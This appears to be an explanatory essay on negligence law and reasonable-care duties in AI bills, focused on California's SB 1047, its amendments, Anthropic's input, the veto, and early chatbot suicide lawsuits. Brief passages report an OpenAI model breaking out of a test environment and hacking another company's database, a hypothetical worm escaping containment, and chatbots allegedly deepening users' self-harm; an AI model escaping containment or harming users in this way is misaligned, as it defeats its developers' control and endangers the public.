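# Reasonable-care duties in AI bills

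## What a duty of reasonable care is and how a statute can impose one

A duty of reasonable care is a legal obligation to take the care that a reasonable person or firm would take in the same circumstances to avoid harming others. It is the core of negligence, the most general American tort (a tort is a wrong for which the injured person can sue for money). Drivers, shopkeepers and chemical plant operators all have this duty. Since 2024, state legislators, and more recently members of Congress, have put the same phrase into bills on artificial intelligence. The drafters name a harm, such as mass casualties or discrimination in hiring, require companies to take reasonable care against it, and leave courts or an attorney general to decide what precautions a company should have taken in a given case. California's SB 1047 and Colorado's AI Act, both from 2024, are the best-known examples.

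AI companies owe a duty of reasonable care even without a statute. Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung pointed out in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (2024) that tort law puts everyone under a general duty to avoid carelessly injuring other people or damaging their property. A developer whose negligence causes physical damage may therefore already have to pay for it. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Ramakrishnan described ordinary negligence as the only tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers under existing law. How much a statute adds therefore depends on what negligence already covers.

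### The elements of negligence

The Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to Tort Law* (2023) lists four things a plaintiff must prove to win a negligence claim: the defendant owed the plaintiff a duty, the defendant breached it, the plaintiff suffered an injury that the law recognises, and the breach caused that injury. The plaintiff must show that each is more than 50 percent likely, which is the ordinary civil standard, according to a Lawfare article on negligence claims against AI developers. A driver who texts through a red light and hits nobody has been careless but owes no damages, because nobody was injured.

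The judge decides whether a duty exists. California's Civil Code makes people generally liable for injuries they cause through lack of care, and courts make exceptions only where public policy clearly supports them, according to the authorities collected in the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 400. Negligence* (2024), a standard jury instruction. Two limits on the duty matter a good deal for AI.

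A defendant generally has no duty to protect people from what somebody else does, unless a special relationship ties the defendant to the victim or to the wrongdoer. Courts have not settled how to treat a developer whose model helps a criminal. Van der Merwe and colleagues think that many courts would hear such a case because AI companies acknowledge that misuse is possible, but that states could split over it, as they have in cases against gun manufacturers over mass shootings.

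The other concerns purely economic loss, meaning money lost without injury to a person or damage to property, which negligence law mostly does not cover. Ramakrishnan gives the example of an AI sales agent that malfunctions through its developer's negligence and defrauds a consumer. Under existing doctrine, the developer owed the consumer no duty of care, and the consumer has no negligence claim against anyone. A job applicant rejected by carelessly designed screening software would probably face the same rule and have to rely on discrimination law instead.

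Causation requires that the injury would not have happened without the breach, and that the link between the two is direct enough to make it fair to hold the defendant responsible. The second requirement usually rules out injuries that nobody could have foreseen. Foreseeability comes up at three points in a case. The judge considers it in general terms when deciding on duty, asking whether this category of careless conduct is likely enough to produce this kind of harm. The jury then considers it on the particular facts, first in deciding whether the defendant was careless and again in deciding whether the carelessness was a legal cause of the injury.

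### How courts decide breach

Breach is the most important element in the AI bills. California's Judicial Council instructs jurors to decide "how a reasonably careful person would have acted" in the defendant's situation, in an instruction that the law firm Nakase Wade reprints as *401. Basic Standard of Care*. The standard is objective, so a defendant's sincere belief that the precautions were adequate is not a defense. Nor does the standard require perfection. Much risky conduct is lawful, and defendants are liable only for taking objectively unreasonable risks, as the newsletter fathomai notes in discussing the duties of AI developers.

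The best-known account of where reasonable risk ends comes from an accident in New York harbor. On January 4, 1944, the barge *Anna C*, carrying flour, lay against a Manhattan pier with five other barges tied up outside it. While working to move another barge, a tug's crew and a harbormaster readjusted the *Anna C*'s lines badly, and all six barges drifted off. A tanker's propeller then broke a hole in the *Anna C*. Two nearby tugs had pumps that could have kept it afloat, but nobody told their crews it was leaking. The barge's attendant, or "bargee", had gone ashore the evening before and stayed away for 21 hours.

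In the Second Circuit's *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (1947), Judge Learned Hand had to decide whether the barge's owner had been careless too, which would reduce what it could recover from the others. Hand went through a century of decisions about absent bargees and found no general rule in them. The reason, Hand wrote, was that the owner's duty depends on three variables: the probability that the barge will break away (P), the gravity of the injury if she does (L), and the burden of adequate precautions (B). An owner who leaves out a precaution is liable if

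B < P × L

that is, if the precaution would have cost less than the harm discounted by its probability.

Hand put no numbers into the formula and reasoned only about which way the variables move. A storm raises the danger, and so does a crowded harbor where crews are constantly moving barges. He weighed that danger against the burden of keeping a bargee aboard, since the barge "must not be the bargee's prison" and people have to go ashore sometimes. He held only that, in that place and at the height of wartime traffic, it was fair to require a bargee aboard during the working hours of daylight unless he had an excuse. Hand left open what the owner owed at night. The owner bore a third of the loss from the sinking.

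For example, suppose a café's tiled entrance gets slippery in the rain. Each year there is a 2 percent chance that a customer falls and breaks a hip, which would cost the customer $50,000 in treatment and lost wages. The expected loss is 0.02 × $50,000, or $1,000 a year. A rubber mat costs $150 a year and would cut the chance of a fall to 0.5 percent, reducing the expected loss by $750. A reasonable owner would therefore lay the mat, and an owner who does not is negligent if a customer falls.

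Now suppose that new tiles would remove the remaining risk at a cost of $800 a year. With the mat in place, only $250 of expected loss is left, so the owner has no obligation to spend $800 on tiles, even though that is less than the original expected loss of $1,000. The relevant comparison is between the cost of each further precaution and the risk it would remove. The answer also depends on the circumstances. If the café stood next to a clinic for frail patients, and the risk with the mat down were still 2 percent, the same tiles would remove $1,000 of expected loss and the owner ought to lay them.

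Because the formula multiplies probability by loss, a remote chance of a large enough loss can justify an expensive precaution. A one-in-ten-thousand chance of a $500 million disaster counts the same as a certain loss of $50,000.

Hand's formula makes the test look more exact than it is in practice. The Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 1001. Basic Duty of Care* (2025), the instruction for injuries on somebody's property, lists factors jurors may consider, including the property's location and how likely it was that someone would come onto it as the plaintiff did, but it contains no equation. The formula is better read as a description of what sensible jurors do when they weigh such factors, and the values of P and L are usually rough guesses.

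### Why industry custom is evidence and not proof

A company accused of carelessness often answers that it did what everyone in its business does. Hand had dealt with that answer fifteen years before the barge case. In March 1928, two tugs were towing strings of coal barges from Norfolk, Virginia, to New York when a gale came up off New Jersey, and each tow lost a barge. The weather bureau broadcast forecasts twice a day. Four other tows had taken shelter behind the Delaware Breakwater after a fairly mild morning report, and the evening report was worse. The two tugs heard neither report because the only radios on board were the masters' private sets, which were broken.

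In *The T.J. Hooper*, Hand (1932) held tugs liable to cargo owners for lacking working radio receivers, although only one towing line on the coast supplied its tugs with radios. A working receiver was cheap and reasonably reliable, and it gave a slow, unwieldy tow warnings the tow could not get any other way. Hand wrote that common practice is usually prudent but is never the measure of prudence, since "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in taking up new devices, so courts have the last word on what care requires.

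The decision is a little less bold than its reputation because Hand found no settled custom about radios. Some tugs had them and some did not, so the court never had to condemn a practice that the whole trade shared. Hand's treatment of an existing statute is also relevant to the AI bills. Congress had already prescribed radio transmitters for ships to call for help, but Hand treated that statute as having no bearing on whether a careful owner would also have supplied a receiver.

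Modern jury instructions apply the same rule. In New Mexico, jurors hear that compliance with industry customs or government rules "is evidence of ordinary care, but it is not conclusive", according to the text on NMOneSource. Falling below the custom hurts a defendant more than meeting it helps, because courts generally treat failure to follow an industry's safety standards as strong evidence of negligence, as van der Merwe and colleagues note. Medicine is a partial exception. Doctors owe their patients the care that prevails in the medical community, so professional practice comes much closer to setting the standard. Under the ordinary rule, an AI developer that tested a model as thoroughly as its competitors do would have good evidence of care, but that evidence would not protect it if a court concluded that all of them were testing too little.

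### What changes when a legislature writes the duty down

Courts built most of negligence law case by case, but a legislature can also create a duty of care. An administrative agency can do so only if the legislature has properly delegated that power to it, according to a ruling quoted in the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 418. Presumption of Negligence per se* (2025).

Tort law already applies to AI companies, but van der Merwe and colleagues list several weaknesses of relying on lawsuits. If a thief uses an AI system to steal someone's bank login, the victim may never learn that AI was involved. Cases take years, and most settle before a court has clarified the law. A company cannot pay more than it is worth, so the threat of damages gives it no extra reason to guard against a disaster that would cost more than that. Some harms, such as election interference, do not consist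 of injuries to particular people. A statutory duty can avoid some of these problems, depending on how legislators draft it.

First, a statute can change who enforces the duty. It can authorise a public official, usually the state attorney general, to sue, so enforcement no longer depends on an injured person with a lawyer and a traceable loss. SB 1047 would have done this.

The remedy changes too. Damages in a negligence case compensate the plaintiff, so they depend on the size of the injury. A civil penalty goes to the state, and the legislature sets the amount. A court may also be able to order the company to stop or change what it is doing (an injunction), which could matter more than any fine if the model is already on the market.

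A negligence claim requires an injury, but a statute can make the breach itself a violation. A company that released a powerful model without reasonable testing could then be in breach on the day of release, even if no harm followed. Legislators can also make penalties depend on harm or risk. According to the *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary*, which was written in the bill's favor, SB 1047 would have let courts impose fines for most violations only if they caused harm or posed an imminent risk to public safety.

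Breach is harder to prove before an injury has occurred. After an accident, the plaintiff can start from the injury and work back to the precaution that would have prevented it, as the cargo owners did with the radios. An attorney general who sues before anything has gone wrong must identify the missing precaution without that help, then argue from tests and forecasts about how likely the harm was and how bad it would have been. The defendant, however, benefits from having its choices judged without a disaster fresh in mind.

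A statute can also settle whether a duty exists. Legislators can name the harm, the companies responsible and the people they mean to protect, and can include economic losses that a judge applying common law would exclude. They decide separately whether injured people can sue under the statute. The duties in SB 1047 would have been in addition to those under other laws, leaving ordinary negligence claims unchanged.

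### Strict liability, bans and lists

Under strict liability, a person who keeps wild animals or stores explosives in a populated area pays for the harm they do, however careful that person was. In the café example, a strictly liable owner would still buy the mat and leave the tiles alone, because the costs of these precautions and the harm they would prevent have not changed, but would have to compensate the customer who slipped anyway. Product liability is partly strict in many states, so industry custom counts for less. In a California design-defect case, a manufacturer generally cannot use industry practice to show that it acted reasonably, according to the law firm Severson's summary of a 2018 decision by the state's supreme court.

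The essay *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* favors strict liability for a class of AI harms because victims would not have to prove a breach. Ramakrishnan objects with the example of a model that teaches programming so well that a novice learns enough to break into a crypto wallet. A general rule of strict liability would make the developer pay for the theft, and might lead developers to withhold useful capabilities from everyone. Ramakrishnan would rather keep negligence and ease the burden of proof, letting a plaintiff reach the jury by showing only that a model had plainly malfunctioned. That seems the better fit for general-purpose models, though victims would still bear the loss whenever the developer was careful.

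A ban on creating unreasonable risk is much closer to the duty of care. A risk is unreasonable if it is too large to be justified by the benefit of the activity and the cost of reducing the risk. At common law, creating such a risk is more or less what negligence means, but a statute can make the ban and the duty separate requirements. SB 1047 would have required developers to take reasonable care in putting safeguards in place, and would have barred them from releasing a model if an unreasonable risk of the named harms remained. A developer could install every safeguard a careful engineer would think of and still have a model too dangerous to release. It would have met the duty to take care with safeguards, but would violate the ban if it released the model.

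Enumerated measures are the specific steps that a law lists, such as an audit, an impact assessment or an incident report. Road traffic law has long combined specific rules with a general duty. In California, drivers must follow the Vehicle Code and also use reasonable care in situations it does not cover, as the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 700. Basic Standard of Care* (2025) explains. A driver can stay under the speed limit and still be negligent for failing to look out for pedestrians. A company can check in advance whether it has complied with a list, but the list may omit the precaution that matters, as the statute did in the tugboat case.

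Under a doctrine called negligence per se, courts can use a specific statutory rule to judge whether a defendant took reasonable care. California courts presume that a defendant was negligent if the defendant violated such a rule, the violation caused the injury, and the rule existed to protect that kind of person from that kind of accident. The defendant can still offer an excuse. The Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 420. Negligence per se* (2025) lists several, including that obeying the law would have created a greater risk. A defendant who obeyed every listed rule may still have been careless. A statute that merely repeats the words "reasonable care" adds little to this analysis, because it requires no conduct more specific than courts would have required already.

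Legislators can give compliance more weight than the common law does, and the AI bills do this in three ways. Under a rebuttable presumption, once a party has shown certain facts, the court treats another fact, such as the use of reasonable care, as established unless the opponent disproves it. An affirmative defense defeats a claim if the defendant pleads and proves it. In California, for example, a defendant who blames the plaintiff's own carelessness bears the burden of proof under the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 405. Comparative Fault of Plaintiff* (2026). A safe harbor protects a company that meets stated conditions from liability or penalty, and the protection can range from complete immunity to relief from a single kind of fine.

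## California's SB 1047: the duty as drafted and amended

State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 on February 7, 2024, to reduce the risk of catastrophes involving the most powerful AI models. LegiScan's *Bill Texts* lists twelve versions, and the drafters changed the standard for developers twice. The final text, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), passed the Assembly 48 to 16 on August 28 and the Senate 30 to 9 the next day, according to Tech Policy Press. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29. No court interpreted the bill, so any account of how its duty would have worked must rely on the wording, the earlier drafts and what people involved wrote about them.

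### Which models and which harms

The bill applied to developers of "covered models". Until 2027, a model would have counted as covered if its developer used more than 10^26 arithmetic operations to train it and that computing power cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices. A person who fine-tuned a covered model, meaning trained it further on additional data, would have become the developer of a new covered model only by using at least 3 × 10^25 operations at a cost of more than $10 million.

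From 2027, the Government Operations Agency could have changed the bill's thresholds for computing operations, but the dollar thresholds would have changed only with inflation. The blogger Zvi, in *Guide to SB 1047*, expected 10^26 operations to cost less than $100 million by then. The agency could have exempted more models by raising the operations thresholds, but it could not have extended the bill to models that cost less than the dollar thresholds.

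The original developer also had duties concerning copies and some modified versions of its model, which the bill called derivatives. The definition of a derivative appears to contain a drafting mistake. It includes a fine-tuned copy if the fine-tuning took no more than 3 × 10^25 operations and cost *more* than $10 million, so a copy fine-tuned for $50,000 seems to fall outside it. Zvi assumed that the original developer would be responsible for cheap fine-tunes. The drafters surely meant that, but a court would have had to depart from the text to reach that result.

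Developers had to guard against "critical harm", which came in four kinds:

- mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure;
- the same scale of loss from a model that acts with little human supervision and does something that would be a serious crime if a person did it;
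- other grave harms to public safety of comparable severity.

The model had to cause the harm or "materially enable" it. Information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere did not count. In *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, Nathan Calvin, who worked for one of the bill's sponsors, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, gave the example of a model that pieces together a bioweapon recipe from obscure virology papers. The harm would count because an ordinary person could not piece together the recipe, even though the papers are public.

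The phrase "materially enable" in SB 1047 would have let the state sue a developer over what a criminal did with its model. The common law does not clearly allow such a suit.

### Where reasonable care appears

The developer's obligations are in section 22603, and the phrase "reasonable care" occurs there five times.

| Provision | Stage | What the developer had to take reasonable care to do |
|---|---|---|
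| (a)(3)(A) | Before training | Avoid producing a model that poses an unreasonable risk of critical harm, using procedures set out in its safety protocol |
| (a)(3)(C) | Before training | Choose a testing procedure that evaluates whether the model or its derivatives pose such a risk |
| (a)(8) | Before training | Put in place other appropriate measures against such risks |
| (b)(3) | Before use or release | Put in place appropriate safeguards to prevent the model from causing or materially enabling critical harm |
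| (b)(4) | Before use or release | Ensure, as far as reasonably possible, that people can trace the model's actions and any resulting critical harm back to it |

The clause on the safety protocol required procedures that would satisfy "the developer's duty to take reasonable care" to avoid producing a dangerous model, but nothing earlier in the section created that duty. The drafters seem to have assumed that developers already owed it, which fits Ramakrishnan's view that ordinary negligence law applies to developers.

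Under clause (a)(8), a developer that had done everything else in the section could still have been in breach if a reasonable developer would have taken some further precaution, comparable to the radio receivers that the tugs lacked in *The T.J. Hooper*.

The second-stage duties would have begun when the developer used the model for anything other than training, reasonable evaluation or legal compliance. A company that used a new model to write its own software, for example, would have owed these duties even if no customer had access to the model yet.

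Other parts of section 22603 list measures without mentioning care. The developer had to be able to promptly shut down the model's training and every copy under its control. It had to record its tests in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them, publish its protocol with limited redactions, and send the attorney general an annual statement of compliance signed by a senior officer. From 2026 it also had to hire an outside auditor every year. It had to report a safety incident, such as the theft of the model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), within 72 hours, and a late report would have violated the bill however careful the developer had been.

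The safety protocol linked the bill's general duty of care to its list of specific requirements. The developer would have had to write down its own precautions, state them objectively enough for a third party to check, and then follow them as written. In effect, each company would have turned the duty of care into specific rules for itself, and breaking one would have been a violation even if a reasonable company might never have adopted that rule.

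Under SB 1047, developers had a reason to promise little in their safety protocols. To counter this, the bill made it a violation in itself to have a protocol too weak to satisfy the duty of care, and it let courts compare each protocol with those of other developers.

Auditors would have had to check compliance with the whole section, including the duties of care. An auditor can easily confirm that a company published its protocol, but would find it much harder to judge whether the company took reasonable care to prevent a mass-casualty attack. Courts normally decide such questions only after hearing evidence from both sides.

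### The separate ban on release

Section 22603(c) would have barred a developer from releasing a covered model, or using it beyond the exempt purposes, "if there is an unreasonable risk" that it would cause or materially enable a critical harm. The term "reasonable care" does not appear in this provision, so a developer that released a model knowing that an unreasonable risk remained would have broken the ban even if it had been careful about safeguards.

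It is less clear how the ban would have applied to a developer that did not know its model was dangerous. Suppose a company spends four months testing a model with outside experts, uses every method a careful competitor would use, and finds no sign that the model can help someone attack a power grid. Six weeks after release, a graduate student discovers that requests in an invented notation make the model produce precise, working instructions for an attack. The company took reasonable care at every stage, but it may still have broken the ban on the day it released the model.

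There is a decent textual argument that SB 1047's ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm could apply even to a developer that had taken reasonable care. The legislature wrote "reasonable care" into the neighboring provisions but not this one, and courts usually assume that such differences are deliberate. The ban depends on whether the risk exists, not on what the developer knew. The considerations for judging whether a developer took reasonable care apply, by their terms, only to the provisions that require it.

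However, "unreasonable risk" is a phrase from negligence law, where judges assess risk by what a reasonable person could have foreseen at the time. A probability depends on the information used to estimate it. If a court used the information available to a careful developer on release day, the company in the example would have complied. A law-firm summary in Inside Global Tech described the ban as applying if unreasonable risks "are found", which supports the same reading, though the bill contains no such condition.

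A court used to negligence cases would probably have preferred the foreseeability reading, at least when deciding whether to punish a past release. But once the student's discovery was known, the company would have had to fix the flaw or stop offering the model. A company that had published the weights could not have taken them back.

Even on the harsher reading, the ban would not have imposed strict liability. If a model posed a small risk that its benefits justified, the developer would not have violated the ban even if a criminal used the model in an attack that did enormous harm.

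### How a court would have judged care

Section 22606(b) lists four considerations for deciding whether a developer used reasonable care:

- the quality of its safety protocol;
- how faithfully it implemented and followed the protocol;
- whether the protocol was inferior, comparable or superior, in quality and implementation, to those of developers of comparably powerful models;
- the quality and rigor with which it investigated, documented, evaluated and managed the risks of critical harm.

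All four considerations are "relevant but not conclusive". Neither side could have had evidence about them excluded as irrelevant, but even all four together would not have settled the matter. An excellent protocol would have been good evidence in a developer's favor, but it would not have created a presumption of care, an affirmative defense or a safe harbor.

The comparison with other developers follows the common-law rule on industry custom, so a developer that matched its competitors could still have been in breach. Senator Scott Wiener's office, in *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly*, quoted him calling the bill "light touch" and saying that it codified commitments the largest companies had already made voluntarily. He was roughly right about having a protocol, but the bill's protocol would have had to satisfy a court, while a company can make a voluntary one as weak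 as it likes.

The considerations cover process at length but set no threshold for acceptable risk. A developer could learn from them that documentation matters and that ignoring its own protocol would badly hurt its case in court, but not whether a one-in-a-million chance of a catastrophe was acceptable.

### Fines, damages and injunctions

Only the attorney general could have sued a developer for breaching section 22603. The fine for a first violation could have been up to 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and the fine for any later violation up to 30 percent. These limits would have been about $10 million and $30 million for a model that had just crossed the $100 million threshold, and $100 million and $300 million for a model with a $1 billion training run.

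A $10 million fine is small compared with the $500 million of damage done by a cyberattack of that size. Damages would have mattered more than the fine, since the attorney general could also have sought compensatory and punitive damages, and the bill did not affect victims' existing negligence claims.

The state could have sought these fines only for a violation that caused death, bodily harm, property damage or theft, or that posed an imminent risk to public safety. That threshold is much lower than the one in Zvi's shortest summary of the bill, which reserved the fines for critical harms. If a breach of the duty led to one death, the state could have sought the full 10 percent.

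The attorney general could have sought an injunction over any violation before harm occurred. Some supporters thought the final amendments had ruled out enforcement before a disaster. Marcus, for example, wrote in *Why California's AI safety bill should (still) be signed into law* that the bill could now basically be used only after something really bad had happened. That was true of most fines and of damages, but not of injunctions. However, Calvin noted that California courts grant injunctions only against wrongful acts that threaten irreparable injury, which is a demanding standard.

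### From "positive safety determination" to "reasonable assurance"

The bill's duty of care was a later addition. An early text, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act*, required a developer to decide before training whether it could make a "positive safety determination". To make one, the developer had to be able to "reasonably exclude the possibility" that the model had a hazardous capability or might come close to having one, while allowing a margin for safety and considering how other people might later modify the model. A hazardous capability was, roughly, the ability to make one of the catastrophic harms significantly easier to cause.

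In April 2024 the drafters renamed this determination a "limited duty exemption". The California Legislature's marked-up text from that month also replaces "require" with "authorize", which made seeking an exemption optional. The new name described the scheme better, because a developer that could vouch for a model before training would be exempt from most of the duties.

The California Legislature's June 5 draft introduced the second standard, reasonable assurance. A developer seeking the exemption had to "provide reasonable assurance" that its model did not have a hazardous capability and would not come close to having one. The draft defined the term only as not meaning "full certainty or practical certainty". Developers without an exemption needed safety protocols that gave reasonable assurance that following them would either avoid hazardous capabilities or prevent unreasonable risk of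 critical harm.

The June draft was much stricter than the enrolled bill in some respects. It barred developers from starting to train a model if an unreasonable risk remained. It also created a Frontier Model Division, a new state office that would issue guidance. Developers without an exemption had to implement all applicable guidance, along with industry best practices, whereas the enrolled bill only required developers to "consider" such material. The June draft also let a court impose the 10 and 30 percent fines before any harm had occurred.

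The June version of SB 1047 let a court grant an injunction only in response to harm or an imminent risk. The enrolled text omits that express limit. The later amendments therefore made it harder to fine a developer early but, at least on paper, easier to get a court order against one.

The four considerations also come from the June draft, which would have required the Frontier Model Division to propose model jury instructions that took account of five factors. California's Judicial Council could then have adopted the instructions or ignored them. The factors included the rigor of a developer's protocol, how it compared with those of other developers, and whether following it fully might have prevented the particular harm. The final list omits the last of these, perhaps because causation is a separate question from care.

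Amendments proposed by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024), which heard the bill on June 18, soon eliminated the exemption and added third-party audits. The phrase "reasonable assurance" stayed in the bill until August.

### What Anthropic asked for and what it got

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, had the most visible influence on the last round of amendments. On July 23, Anthropic (2024) told the chair of the Assembly Appropriations Committee that it would support the bill only if the legislature made a long list of changes. Its main objection was that the state could sue a developer whose tests did not provide "reasonable assurance", even if no harm had occurred. Anthropic thought that nobody yet knew enough about AI safety to set such standards. It said that its senior staff had spent months on the company's own safety policy, and that the first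 attempt to apply the policy to a product uncovered many ambiguities.

Anthropic proposed an approach it called deterrence. Companies would have to publish a protocol and be honest about it, but could decide its contents. If a weak protocol materially contributed to a catastrophe, the company would share liability. The letter argued that a laptop maker cannot realistically stop a terrorist from using its product to plan an attack, whereas a developer can in principle train a model to refuse. In Anthropic's view, developers therefore have a duty to investigate catastrophic misuse and take reasonable measures against it.

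Wiener accepted a good part of the list:

| Anthropic's request | Enrolled text |
|---|---|
| Before harm, enforce only against a missing protocol, false statements about it or an imminent catastrophe | Most fines need harm or imminent risk, but injunctions cover every violation |
| Leave the protocol's content to the company | No: the protocol must satisfy the duty of reasonable care |
| Make the protocol's quality a factor in judging reasonable care after a catastrophe | Yes, with three further considerations and no need for a catastrophe |
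| Abolish the Frontier Model Division | Yes, but the Government Operations Agency takes over some of its powers |
| Remove references to perjury | Yes |
| Remove uniform pricing rules for computing power and models | Yes |
| Remove customer checks by operators of large computing clusters | No |
| Allow 15 days for incident reports | No, still 72 hours |
| Remove the catch-all category of critical harm | No |

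TechRepublic's *Controversial California AI Law Moves Forward with Amendments from Anthropic* lists the switch from "reasonable assurance" to "reasonable care" among the changes in that version. Anthropic's letter criticizes the first phrase and uses the second, but its detailed list of changes does not include replacing one with the other throughout the bill. Anthropic wanted courts to consider reasonable care after a catastrophe, but the legislature went considerably further and made it a continuing obligation, in force from before training.

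In a second letter to Newsom on August 21, Anthropic (2024) placed the amended bill "halfway" between the version it had suggested and the original. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the benefits now likely outweighed the costs, though the company was not certain. One benefit was that the bill clarified the standard of care and tied a developer's liability to the quality of its protocol. But Anthropic worried that auditors would have to measure compliance with language about "reasonable care" under rules a state agency had yet to write. It also called the attorney general's power to seek injunctions before any harm occurred "a vector for overreach".

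### Whether reasonable care was a lower bar

Supporters of the bill disagreed about how much the August change had weakened it. Zvi called reasonable care "a more relaxed standard" but still thought the bill well worth passing. Marcus found the new standard "somewhat weak" and feared that companies worth billions or trillions of dollars would easily defeat it in court. Calvin presented the change mostly as a clarification, arguing that the bill should focus on testing and reducing risk because models can behave unexpectedly and nobody can foresee every harm. Calvin added that reasonable care is the most common standard in tort law.

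In explaining the change, Calvin more or less concedes that it lowered the standard. An assurance is a statement about the model, and a developer can do everything right and still be unable to give one. For example, outside biologists might test a new model for three months and find that it offers no useful help with making a pathogen. They still could not say whether someone could fine-tune a copy that would, because no reliable test for that exists.

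Under the original wording, the developer could hardly have excluded the possibility. Under the June wording, the answer would have depended on how much doubt a "reasonable" assurance allows, and the developer would have carried the risk of guessing wrong. Under the enrolled bill, the remaining doubt would not have breached the duty of care if a careful developer would have done no further testing and added no further safeguards.

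The difference shrinks when a developer could have found the danger but did not look for it, because that developer fails either test. The release ban also preserved part of the older standard's effect. In the pathogen example, the developer would still have had to consider whether the unresolved doubt amounted to an unreasonable risk and, if so, withhold the model.

By August, the bill's standard had dropped to the general duty that tort law already imposes. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* defended the bill on this ground, arguing that it largely clarified an existing obligation. Ramakrishnan told Marcus much the same, and added that tort law cannot deter people who do not know that it applies to them. Making the duty known is a real but modest benefit. The bill's main additions to existing law would have been public protocols, audits and a public official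 with power to sue. The limit on fines before harm therefore probably weakened the bill more than the change of wording did. A careless developer that caused no harm would have faced at most an injunction, not a fine, under either wording.

### Why Newsom vetoed the bill

The Office of the Governor's *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024) describes the bill as requiring safeguards against catastrophic harm and notes that 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies are in California. Newsom objected mainly to the bill's choice of which models to cover. He argued that regulating only the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", when smaller, specialized models might prove just as dangerous or more so. Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047* reproduces that passage.

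Newsom also objected that the bill did not consider whether a system operates in a high-risk environment, makes critical decisions or handles sensitive data, in a passage quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Newsom vetos 'well-intentioned' AI safety bill* (2024). He wanted regulation to be based on an "empirical trajectory analysis" of AI systems and their capabilities, according to *California ai safety bill 1047 vetoed gavin newsom*.

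Newsom did not give the care standard as a reason for his veto. He complained of "stringent" standards, but as part of his argument that the bill regulated models based on their size instead of their use. He did not call reasonable care too vague, as industry critics had, or too weak, as Marcus had. He agreed that the state needed safety protocols and that bad actors should face "clear and enforceable" consequences. His objections would have applied equally to a bill that required only the audit, the shutdown capability and the incident reports.

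Newsom did not hold firmly to the objection about size either. In 2025 he signed Wiener's SB 53, which also applies to large developers. But it requires them to be transparent about their safety measures, according to KQED's *Newsom Signs California AI Transparency Bill Tailored to Meet Tech Industry Tastes*.

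## What reasonable care would require of a model developer

SB 1047 never reached a court, but people have begun to sue AI companies for negligence under ordinary tort law, which raises much the same question about reasonable care.

The precautions a developer might take are fairly well known. Ramakrishnan describes how a developer can test what a model can do and how often it misbehaves, then train it further to misbehave less often. A company that runs the model on its own servers can watch for suspicious requests, verify customers' identities, suspend accounts and fix flaws found after release. It also has to protect the weights from theft, including by hostile governments and its own staff.

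A developer owes some of this care before anyone outside the company uses the model. In 2024, van der Merwe and colleagues imagined a case in which researchers ask a new model to write a computer worm, and the worm escapes the test environment and damages millions of machines. They thought the company might be liable for careless containment. In July 2026, an OpenAI model broke out of a contained test environment and hacked another company's online database. Ramakrishnan calls this the first known escape of its kind and argues that negligence law can cover such cases, but that product liability would be harder to apply because it mostly depends on a sale.

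When several companies contribute to one AI product, Mark Geistfeld, a tort scholar at New York University, would tie each company's duties to what it controls. In Consumer Finance Monitor's *AI Liability Comes Into Focus* (2026), Geistfeld gave the example of a diagnostic model trained only on white men, which would predictably miss tumors in other patients. The company that chose the training data is the one that could have prevented those errors. If another firm builds a hospital product on the model, that firm may be the only one able to monitor how doctors use the product.

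### What the first lawsuits have decided

The best-known suit concerns Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old who died by suicide in February 2024 after forming an intense attachment to a Character.AI chatbot. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its founders and Google. Her claims included negligence and product liability, and she blamed the chatbot's humanlike design and lack of safeguards, according to AI Frontiers' *We're Not Ready for AI Liability* (2025).

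In 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed almost all of Garcia's claims to proceed, including negligence. The judge also rejected Character.AI's argument that the First Amendment protected the chatbot's output (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*, 2025). On a motion to dismiss, a judge assumes the plaintiff's allegations are true and asks only whether they would amount to a legal claim, so the ruling did not decide what Character.AI should have done differently. Ramakrishnan cites a January 2026 report that the companies had agreed to settle Garcia's case and four related ones, which meant a jury would not decide that question in those cases.

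The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, sued OpenAI in August 2025. Their *First Amended Complaint* pleads negligent design and negligent failure to warn alongside strict product liability. Geistfeld expects plaintiffs to routinely plead both negligence and strict liability, because courts have not settled whether an AI model is a product or a service.

OpenAI replied that ChatGPT did not cause the death. It said the chatbot had directed Raine to seek help more than 100 times and that he had reported suicidal thoughts going back years, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025). A jury might find that so many referrals were a reasonable response, or it might ask why the conversations went on after the software had picked up signs of danger that many times.

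According to a summary by the law firm McGuireWoods (2025), the plaintiffs in another case, *Shamblin*, say that ChatGPT could have refused or ended conversations about self-harm and could have had a much stronger procedure for users in crisis. They say effective guardrails were already in use elsewhere. They also fault OpenAI for building up extensive data about the user's suicidal thoughts. If they can prove that better guardrails existed, they will have an argument like the cargo owners' in *The T.J. Hooper*.

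Causation may be harder to prove than carelessness in these suits. Geistfeld compares them to cases about drugs and toxic chemicals, where plaintiffs can often show only that exposure raised the risk by some percentage. Geistfeld said courts should not excuse plaintiffs from proving causation, but if no victim could ever prove it, the developer would in effect owe no duty.

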